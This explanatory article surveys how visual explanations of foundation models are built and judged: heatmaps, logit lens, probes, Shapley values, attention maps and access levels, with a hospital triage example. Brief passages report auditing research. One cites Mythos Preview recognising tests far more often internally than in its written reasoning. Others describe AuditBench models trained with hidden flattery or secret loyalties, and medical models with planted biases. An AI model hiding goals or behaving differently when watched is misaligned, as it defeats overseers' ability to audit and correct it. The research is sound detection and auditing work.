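# Visual explanations of foundation models: how they are made, checked and kept ethical

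## What visual explanations show and what is asked of them

A visual explanation is a display that helps people understand why an artificial intelligence model behaves as it does. It may be a heatmap laid over a sentence, a grid of words with one column for each layer of the model, a diagram of connected parts, or a chart of a hundred answers to the same question. People now make many of them for foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Examples include GPT, which writes text, and CLIP, which matches images to captions. The boundary of the category is disputed. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has fixed how much data counts as broad, and for that reason it leaves out image models trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

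A foundation model has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a person can't understand the model just by reading them. Visual explanations are easier to follow for readers who know roughly what happens between a prompt and an answer.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a transformer language model will probably continue with "Paris". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this sentence to teach non-experts what goes on inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose parameters anyone can download.

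A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model processes and generates. A token is often a whole word, but "Colosseum" is four tokens in this model. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 126. The numbers that the model computes along the way for a given input are its activations.

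At every token position there is one running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. If $x_0$ is the vector a token starts with and $f_l$ is what layer $l$ adds, then after $L$ layers the stream holds

$$x_L = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_L$$

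Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it out. Because everything passes through this sum, many displays of a model's internal activity show the residual stream at different depths.

Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. At the last word of the prompt, "of", a head might bring in information from the position of "Tower". The head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position $j$, mixes the values using weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and writes the result, $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, into the stream at position $i$. A picture of the attention weights alone shows where the information came from but omits what the head moved, which depends on the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. At each position, a head can use information only from that position and earlier ones,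 so nothing the model computes at "Eiffel" can depend on "city".

The second part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are called neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and a model has many layers, so the stream has to carry information from far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the stream's axes, and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match, would not change what the model does, so a single coordinate of the stream need not mean anything. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, and they call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one concept, such as French landmarks. People name features by interpreting them, and those interpretations can be wrong.

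After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. This is next-token prediction. To produce a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The picking matters too. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, built a web page that runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in the reader's browser. The page includes a slider for temperature, a number $T$ that divides the scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities:

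$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the prompt "Data visualization empowers users to", the page shows the same model giving "visualize" a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a high one.

A chat window hides nearly all of this, including the fact that a transformer predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, not only at the end. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who found this so confusing that discussing it took up much of the session.

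### Inside the model, or what comes out of it

Some displays draw on activations. *InTraVisTo* (2025) presents a tool with two such views. A grid translates the model's internal state into words at every layer and token position, and a flow diagram shows how information accumulates towards the next token. In the Eiffel Tower example, a similar grid from Lincroft and colleagues shows "France" ranked first and "Paris" third at layer 20 above the token "Tower", which readers could not learn from the model's answer.

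The grid alone does not show that the model uses the information it holds there. Testing this requires changing something, which is called an intervention. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The copied state was therefore enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts, but the model may also keep the information elsewhere, and the same spot may not matter for another pair of landmarks.

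Other displays collect a model's outputs instead of showing its internals. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model many times for a short biography of an invented historical figure. Most of the figures were called Elara, and most of the biographies followed the same sentence pattern. A user who saw only one biography might have thought it was inventive. Their tool, GROVE, merges the answers into a single graph in which each answer is a path, with shared phrases as thick trunks and differences as branches. In their experiments, people compared the diversity of two sets of answers more accurately with the graph, but were better at spotting specific differences with a plain list.

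Outsiders can chart the outputs of any model that answers questions, including commercial models whose activations they cannot access. Such a chart shows how often the name Elara appears and whether changing the prompt removes it. Explaining why the name appears requires examining the model's internals, where the evidence usually comes from one prompt at a time.

### Finding something out and telling someone

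The purpose of a display matters as much as its raw material. *The Stories We Tell About Data* (2022) makes the usual distinction between exploratory visualisation, which helps an analyst gain insights and form hypotheses, and explanatory visualisation, which informs somebody else. In *Explanatory Journeys*, Roberts, Butcher and colleagues (2021) place presentation between the two, as displays in which an author leads the audience through a story. They reserve "explanatory" for displays that teach a process while letting the reader explore. Their example is a tool that helps people in Wales work out where to take a complaint about housing or schooling. They argue that designers will make different choices for each purpose, including which software to use and where to publish.

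*ConceptViz* (2025) describes an exploratory system for foundation models, in which an analyst searches for features, works out what they seem to represent and then checks that interpretation. Transformer Explainer is explanatory. It shows one layer and one attention head at a time, and reduces several supporting operations to dots and lines, because instructors thought the extra mathematics would overwhelm beginners. In a study of 90 non-experts by Cho and colleagues, its users answered 73% of quiz questions correctly, significantly better than people who had studied a blog post or a video.

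Exploratory tools are more common, but most people cannot use them. *AnimatedLLM* (2026) observes that existing tools mostly target researchers or fairly knowledgeable readers, and Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, say much the same of tools for analysing model internals. Giving the public a display made for experts does not solve the problem, because the two groups may read it differently. *New Thinking on, and with, Data Visualization* (2018) gives the example of blue, which means hot to a physicist, since bluer light carries more energy, but cold to almost everyone else. Even heatmaps take some learning, and ten of the thirteen philosophy students said they were slightly familiar with them or not familiar at all.

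A second difficulty concerns evidence. One of those students gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This is a useful exploratory result because it suggests many further prompts to try. On a slide, with "steward" circled in red, it would look like proof that the model thinks in stereotypes. The student doubted that it supported any firm conclusion about the model in general. Such caution may be unusual. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) cites a study of professional analysts in which only a handful mentioned that having an insight involves asking how confident one can be in it. When an exploratory picture is reused as an explanation, its caption should state how many prompts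 it is based on.

### How two surveys divided the field

*Foundation Models Meet Visualizations* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts displays by the stage of a model's life cycle at which people would use them.

| Stage | What the displays are for | An example | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Generating, merging, selecting and correcting training data | LinguisticLens groups near-identical sentences in machine-written datasets | 7 |
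| Training diagnosis | Explaining how the model works and finding what makes it inaccurate or slow | AttentionViz plots attention patterns across many inputs | 7 |
| Adaptation steering | Fine-tuning, writing prompts and using human feedback | PromptIDE compares the results of differently worded prompts | 8 |
| Model evaluation | Presenting scores and supporting human judgement | Neo extends the table of which categories a model confuses | 4 |

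The field was still young when Yang and colleagues surveyed it. They found no work on merging data from several sources or on selecting data, although both are central to training a large model. All six works on correcting data came from research on older kinds of deep learning, and the survey included them because their methods ought to carry over. The survey found only one example of work on judging free-form answers, which most chatbot users do regularly, and that example dealt with computer vision.

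A year later, *Visualizing Large Language Models*, by Braşoveanu, Scharl and colleagues, surveyed a narrower subject and organised it differently. It covers work from 2020, the year of GPT-3, onwards and includes only papers whose main point is a visualisation system or method. It excludes chatbot interfaces and most commercial tools. The survey has five domains: mechanisms (such as prompting and instruction tuning), causality, explainable AI, evaluation, and applications. Text heatmaps appear in nearly all of them, alongside ordinary bar and line charts.

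Braşoveanu and colleagues fairly call their survey a starting point rather than a comprehensive study. They selected works partly by how much attention each had received on channels such as LinkedIn. The survey lists only two works under interpretability, one of which is Anthropic's extraction of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anyone who relied on it for displays of internal activity would have missed most of the later work. By January 2025, Kazmierczak and colleagues could collect 122 studies on vision models alone. Of these, 96 used a foundation model to build explanations, and only 26 tried to explain foundation models themselves.

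### Four requirements

Yang and colleagues wrote that visualisation techniques should respect transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, and called for research into frameworks and guidelines. They did not define these four terms. All four have long histories in ethics and law, but they can have fairly specific meanings when applied to something as small and concrete as a display.

**Transparency** means showing what matters for the reader's question and stating what the display omits. Every display omits something. A grid of words for each layer leaves out anything in the model that does not resemble a word, and Transformer Explainer shows only one head. Lincroft and colleagues treat concealment as a design decision, and they put the caveat beside the result because they expect readers to miss the connection otherwise. A display can disclose every omission and still misdescribe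 the model, so faithfulness needs separate tests.

**Fairness** requires a display to expose unequal treatment by the model and to serve all its readers equally. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment with displays for parole decisions that include a dashed red line marking the model's overall bias. The researchers had no access to the model behind COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, so they generated the explanations from random numbers. The experiment is therefore evidence of how people respond to such a display, but not of how COMPAS behaves. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the term epistemic fairness for the second requirement, "the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations". *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) offers a practical version for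 human resources software, asking designers to check that fairness charts are clear to users with little statistical background.

**Privacy** means that a display reveals no one's data. The risk comes from the material that makes displays convincing, such as training examples or real users' prompts. The risk also varies with the form of the explanation, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) lists measuring that variation as an open problem.

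**Accountability** means that someone is responsible for a visual explanation and that others can check it. This requires at least the name of whoever is responsible, the model version, and the prompts and settings used to produce the image. The people with the most at stake are often those the model has judged. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) connects disclosure and explanation with these people's ability to contest an outcome or bring a discrimination case, and some laws now impose duties to disclose or explain.

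The four often support one another. For example, an explanation that outsiders can check also makes a fairness audit easier. But they can also conflict, and *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) highlights the conflict between transparency and privacy, since a detailed explanation may reveal sensitive training data. Suppose a hospital adapts a language model to its own records and publishes a page about a feature labelled "kidney failure". The page lists the passages that activate the feature most strongly, because outsiders need them to judge whether the label fits. One of the passages is a real patient's discharge note. The hospital could replace it with an invented note, but readers would then see how the feature responds to text the hospital chose, and would have to trust the hospital about what activated the feature in the real records.

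## Choosing the reader, the question and the method

Anyone making a visual explanation must first decide who will read it, what that person needs to know, and what form will suit them. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) call these the Who, the What and the How in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*. They complain that most technical work in explainable AI (XAI) assumes a generic user.

The What takes the most work. Dhar and colleagues sort methods along four axes. Scope is whether a method explains one answer or the model's general behaviour. Focus is whether it relates inputs to outputs or examines internal parts. Specificity is how much access it needs to the model's internals, and operational cost is the computing and waiting time it requires. For the How, they list numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools, which designers can combine. Each format has a typical failing. For example, readers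 need statistical fluency to understand numbers, they tend to read too much into pictures, and a fluent paragraph can give them a false sense of understanding.

Dhar and colleagues built the framework from earlier literature and illustrated it with one imagined hospital. They did not test whether it leads to better explanations, and they describe their pairings of methods with readers as starting points.

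### Four readers of one model

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and the model has rated several allergic reactions as routine.

The developer knows the software well but usually knows little medicine. They want to know whether the model failed to detect the symptoms or detected them and still gave a rating of "routine", because the two faults need different repairs. To find out, they need displays of the model's internal workings. These can be slow and technical because a developer will tolerate both.

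An outside auditor knows something about both fields and wants to know how common the error is and whether it affects some patients more than others. The auditor needs results from many cases rather than one vivid example, and enough detail for someone else to rerun those cases.

The nurse or doctor who reads the rating knows the medicine but has little background in machine learning, and may have only a minute to spare. They must decide whether to act on the rating for this patient. Dhar and colleagues add that a senior cardiologist and an overburdened junior doctor differ in how much time they have and how much they trust automation.

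The patient wants to know why nobody called back, and what to do about it. Dhar and colleagues warn that people in this position often learn enough to comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it. Supplying an explanation may not fix this. Two of the seven experts Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist interviewed for *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) pointed out that users must also understand what they receive.

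The framework is less helpful for choosing a format for the patient. Dhar and colleagues recommend pictures for people affected by a decision in their text, but their table of formats doesn't list those people in the row for pictures. A hospital would have to try pictures and other formats with patients.

### What designers have done so far

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews interfaces that researchers have built and tested with people. It covers 146 papers published since 2013, selected from 7,084 search results. Health was the most common field (38 papers), followed by finance (20). Heatmaps were the most common kind of picture, ahead of bar charts and trend lines. About two thirds of the interfaces were interactive.

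Most of this experience comes from models unlike the ones discussed here. The systems worked on tables of data in 61 papers and on text in only 19. Seven papers displayed neuron activations. Advice drawn from a chart of a patient's lab results may not apply to a grid of words for 80 layers.

Cappuccio and colleagues also found that 21 papers left out the Who by not specifying any user. They counted 48 papers aimed at domain experts, 38 at non-experts and 22 at AI experts. Few designers worked with readers from the start, and the review counted only four focus groups, against 53 controlled experiments. Evaluations measured trust most often (33 papers), while only 14 papers measured how well people performed their task and eight measured transparency. A team that copied the usual evaluation would probably learn whether readers trusted the display but might not learn whether it helped them.

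The design advice in these papers is sensible but rather general: use plain language, show how uncertain the model is, and let readers ask for more detail. Cappuccio and colleagues put it on a website called HERMES, where designers can filter guidelines by criteria such as field, type of user and type of model. Each guideline links to the paper behind it, and the site suggests ways to evaluate the result. For now the site is most useful as an index to the literature, because they have not yet tested it with users and admit that many of the guidelines are too broad for specialised cases.

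### What access allows

A designer may know exactly which display a reader needs and still be unable to make it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

- **Black-box access** means sending prompts and reading the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.
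- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations.
- **White-box access** covers all activations and gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, and lets the user alter the model's internal states.

Anyone with suitable hardware has white-box access to a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama or Qwen. Frontier models, the most capable ones, are often closed, which means the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the outputs. A hospital that uses a closed model can chart many answers, delete words from a message and rerun it, or compare how the model rates different groups of patients. It can't make a word grid, a feature page or a circuit graph unless the developer cooperates. It could make them for an open model that gives similar answers, but they would describe the open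 model, which may work differently inside.

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of frontier models often have only black-box access, and that two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Developers have reason to be cautious, because outsiders can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture. A possible compromise is to let evaluators analyze a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

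Until that is common, the public will mostly see the inside of closed models through displays made by their developers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview for signs that it recognised when it was being tested. The model's written reasoning showed this recognition at a rate of 0.8%, while its internal states suggested a rate of 6.5%. Nobody could check the second figure from outputs alone. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a developer's own staff. It evaluates frontier models and would benefit from such a rule, but its argument also applies to anyone who has to judge a display of a closed model.

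### Matching the question to a method

Methods also differ in which part of the process they examine. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 70 works and groups methods by whether they deal with training data, input words, the model's internals or the model's own account of its reasoning. The table combines this survey with the axes from Dhar and colleagues. "Considering" is loose shorthand for the information present in a model's activations.

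| Question | Method family | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which words mattered? | Remove or replace words and rerun | Queries | Often hundreds of queries per answer | The edited text may be unnatural |
| Which words mattered? | Gradients | Weights | Low for one answer, high for large batches | Sensitivity to a small change can differ from the effect of removing a word |
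| What would have changed the answer? | Counterfactuals: similar inputs that lead to a different answer | Queries | Moderate | Many alternatives exist, and the designer picks which to show |
| What was it considering? | Logit lens: translate internal states into vocabulary words | Activations and the output matrix | Low | Misses anything that does not resemble a word |
| What was it considering? | Probes: small classifiers that look for one property | Activations and labelled examples | Moderate | The model may not use what the probe finds, and probes often fail on new data |
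| What was it considering? | Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features | Activations from many texts | High to train | People name the features and can get them wrong |
| Which internal parts produced the answer? | Swap activations and trace circuits | Full, including the power to change activations | Very high | Most studies cover simple tasks |
| Does it treat groups alike? | Matched prompts that differ only in the group | Queries | Grows with the number of groups and cases | Can reveal a difference without explaining it |
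| Where did it learn this? | Trace the answer to training examples | Weights and training data | Very high | Developers rarely release the data, and the estimates rest on strong assumptions |
| What reason does it give? | Ask the model | Queries | One query | The stated reason may not match the computation |

More access to a model does not always give a better answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the internals. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which do need that access, helped little on any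 type of model.

The agent was a language model, so the result is weak evidence of what a skilled person could do with the same displays. The result may also depend on how the researchers made the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 19 other models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept their general knowledge through the extra training (a correlation of 0.76). If training damaged some of the AuditBench models, the logit lens may work better on an ordinary model. Still, a team with full access would do well to try the quick output methods first.

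### One triage note, two explanations

Now take a single message to the hospital: "I started a new blood pressure tablet on Monday. My lips have been swollen since this morning. Can I get an appointment?" The model's note reads "Possible side effect of medication. Routine appointment within a week." A clinician will know that swollen lips after starting some of these drugs can be an emergency.

Dhar and colleagues describe an imagined hospital whose model predicts whether a heart-failure patient will return within 30 days. A bar chart shows the clinician what raised the risk: a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15). A triage note is harder to explain because it is prose, with no single number to divide among the inputs. A hospital explaining a triage note first has to choose an outcome to measure, and the urgency rating is the obvious one.

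If the model is open, the hospital could also examine its internal workings. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, did this with Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of them hazardous. They used the logit lens to look for words such as "emergency" and "ambulance". Even when the model's answer flagged the hazard, these words had an average rank of 13,380 out of 152,064 at the final layer. The researchers took this reading at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to begin a sentence, and few sentences begin with such words. The low ranks therefore don't show that the model missed the danger, though a clinician who saw that grid might well conclude that it had.

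Probes gave the opposite impression, separating hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The model's own answers caught only 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues call this a gap between what the model knows and what it does. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the two percentages measure different things and the 45% rose to 73% with a better program for reading the answers. A single doctor also wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real messages, so a probe that could only tell the two halves apart would score about 83%. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an alarm that sends a case to a human, which seems a better use than showing its score to a clinician as an explanation.

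A display made from outputs is more useful to the clinician. The hospital could run the message 20 times with the sentence about the lips and 20 times without it, then show the results beside the patient's words. Suppose the rating is "urgent" in six of the runs with the sentence and in none of the runs without it. The clinician can see at a glance that the symptom affects the rating and that the rating is unstable, which is reason enough to ignore the rating and call the patient. This takes 40 queries and works on a closed model. If the service returns token probabilities, two queries may be enough.

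If the hospital adds a written summary, the text should come from the same results as the picture. This doesn't happen in Dhar and colleagues' example, where the sentence accompanying the bar chart replaces high blood pressure with "multiple prior readmissions".

The patient needs a different explanation, one that begins with what to do now. It should then say that a computer program suggested a routine appointment, whether a member of staff checked the suggestion, and how to have it reviewed. It should also show which words came from the program and which from a person, a concern that Hoque and colleagues call provenance. A counterfactual could do harm here, although it would normally suit this reader. "The program would have rated your case urgent if you had mentioned trouble breathing" may be true of the model, but a patient with swollen lips could take it as advice to wait. A clinician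 should approve any such sentence before the patient sees it.

Neither explanation would show whether the model rates women's messages as less urgent than men's, because each covers only one patient. Wang and colleagues planted such biases in medical models, including one that led a model to choose lower doses for Asian patients. They measured the biases by comparing answers to sets of cases that differed only in whether the patient belonged to the targeted group. The hospital only needs to query its own model to make the same comparison, and should do so before it explains any single note. Otherwise it might tell a patient that her symptoms were the reason for a rating that also depended on her sex.

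## Showing which parts of the input mattered

An input heatmap colours each part of a prompt or picture by its attribution, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. Researchers compute attributions from gradients, by removing parts of the input, or as Shapley values, which average the effects of many removals. Attention maps look similar, but they show where one component of the model took information from, and that component may have had little effect on the output.

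### Gradients

Let $F(x)$ be the number to explain, such as the probability of "Paris" after the Eiffel Tower prompt. Multiplying each input number, $x_i$, by its gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, gives a simple attribution:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each token is a vector of many such numbers, so the software adds up their scores and colours the word by the total. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 or 32 pixels on a side, and treats each patch as a token. Similarly, the software adds up the scores of the pixels in each patch.

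*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ to show how gradient-based attribution can fail. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. A heatmap based on gradients can therefore miss the word that decided the model's output if the score has already levelled off.

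Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral input called the baseline, $x'$, and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, each heatmap takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

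Somebody has to choose the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero. On a chest X-ray, where air looks black, the air around a collapsed lung might get almost no colour even if the model had relied on it.

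*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a small example of how much the choice of baseline matters. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. If the baseline is (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. If the baseline is (1, 0), the second input gets all the credit, because only it changes along the path. Both results are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines, and a reader who sees only the colours can't tell which baseline the designer chose.

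### Removal and Shapley values

Anyone who can query a model can measure removal. The attribution of part $i$ is the drop in the score when that part is missing:

$$r_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

In the hospital example, the model rated the message urgent in 30% of runs, and in none after the hospital deleted the sentence about swollen lips, so that sentence scores 0.30. Suppose that deleting the sentence about the new tablet instead lowers the rate to 10%, so it scores 0.20. The two scores add up to 0.50, more than the original rate of 0.30. This happens because the sentences matter most in combination. Deleting either one breaks the combination, so both scores in the heatmap include its effect.

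Shapley values avoid the double counting. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the $d$ parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the parts in the set $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time. Suppose the score for "urgent" is 0 when both sentences are missing. The lips sentence adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The tablet sentence adds 0 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is 0.10. The two values sum to 0.30, which is the score with both sentences present.

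Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because each additional part of the input doubles the number of combinations. A picture cut into a 7-by-7 grid of patches has $2^{49}$ combinations, or about 560 trillion. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of random orders in which the parts are added. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. *TokenSHAP* (2024) applies sampling to prompts by removing each token on its own, adding a random selection of other combinations, and having the model write a response to each. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by using a nearest-neighbour model, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute. It improved the accuracy of tracing answers to their supporting text by 11–23% on two benchmarks. However, the values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour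 model, and the language model may weigh the same text differently.

Both methods depend on how "missing" is defined. A sentence with a word cut out may be ungrammatical, and a picture with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because the input is strange. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a neater option for vision transformers, which masks the unwanted patches in every attention head so that the model uses only the rest. This avoids the grey square, but a model that was not trained on partial pictures may still behave oddly.

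The results also depend on the size of the parts removed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed text from yes-or-no reading questions and compared the effects in different language models. The median agreement between models was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. Removing a sentence disturbed the models by similar amounts but often changed their answers differently. A hospital that can't afford to run removal tests on a closed model should therefore not rely on a word-by-word heatmap from an open one.

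When a model writes out its reasoning, a late word may depend on the prompt mainly through earlier words that the model wrote, so a heatmap that links the late word directly to the prompt misses part of the prompt's influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows the influence through the generated text. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method beat the direct approach in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. The comparisons used tests that alter the input and measure how the output changes, so they favour methods that identify the parts of the input whose removal affects the output.

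Attribution methods often disagree about which parts of the input mattered. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can have every property one would reasonably want, so a better method will not end the disagreement. The practical remedy is disclosure. A heatmap's caption should at least name the method, the baseline or the way of removing parts, and the exact output the heatmap explains. Sarpong and Commey include such items in a ten-point reporting checklist.

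### What an attention map leaves out

Attention weights are tempting because the model has already computed them. For each token position $i$, an attention head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each position it can draw on, a key vector $k_j$. It scores the pair and turns the scores into weights with softmax, the formula that also gives token probabilities:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

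Here $d$ is the number of values in a key. Researchers say that position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ when the weight $A_{ij}$ is large.

For example, a head at the last word of the Eiffel Tower prompt might be able to draw on only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies each weight by that token's value vector, which holds the information the head moves. In this example, the value vectors have the lengths shown here, measured after multiplication by the output matrix $W_O$.

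| Token | Score | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "city" | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| "Tower" | 0 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |

An attention map would colour "The" darkest and leave "Tower" nearly white, although "Tower" contributes more than six times as much.

This happens in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT, a 2018 language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that many heads gave very large weights to the token that marks the end of a passage, even though changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for this token were short, and tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the heads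 were in effect doing nothing. BERT also reduced the influence of common words by giving them short vectors, which an attention map can't show. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2, where tokens with little attention can have much longer value vectors.

A map of weight times length is therefore a better display, and it takes little extra computation. It still shows only what one head adds to the residual stream. Another head may cancel that contribution, or later layers may not use it.

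### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, many papers presented attention maps as showing why a model gave its answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this claim on tasks such as classifying film reviews and medical records. Their models were mostly recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word, with one layer of attention on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

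Attention did not consistently agree with gradients, and changing the attention weights did not consistently change the prediction. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and for posts about hockey and baseball it was about 0.1. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006, and a search found weights that put the attention on "was" and left the prediction the same. Medical records of diabetes were an exception, probably because a few telling words are enough to decide those cases.

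Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the cause. By the time the model applies attention, the vector at "waste" already contains information from the surrounding words, so a large weight there need not mean that the word itself mattered. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. The same problem may also affect transformers, because every layer after the first works on vectors that earlier attention heads have mixed.

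Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention with parameters trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace broke that link by adjusting the weights separately for each review. Since an average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, it would be surprising if no other weights could produce the same number. Finding another explanation also does not make the first one false.

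Their experiments were more informative than this argument. They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On news articles the accuracy score (F1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention for that task, and shuffling the weights there proves little. They then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, and succeeded, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a plain network that handles every word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original attention had evidently picked out useful words. On anaemia records, however, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

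The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, but argue that it may still provide a plausible one. Plausibility is a poor reason for a clinician or a judge to rely on a display, since a picture of the wrong cause is more dangerous when it looks plausible than when it looks odd.

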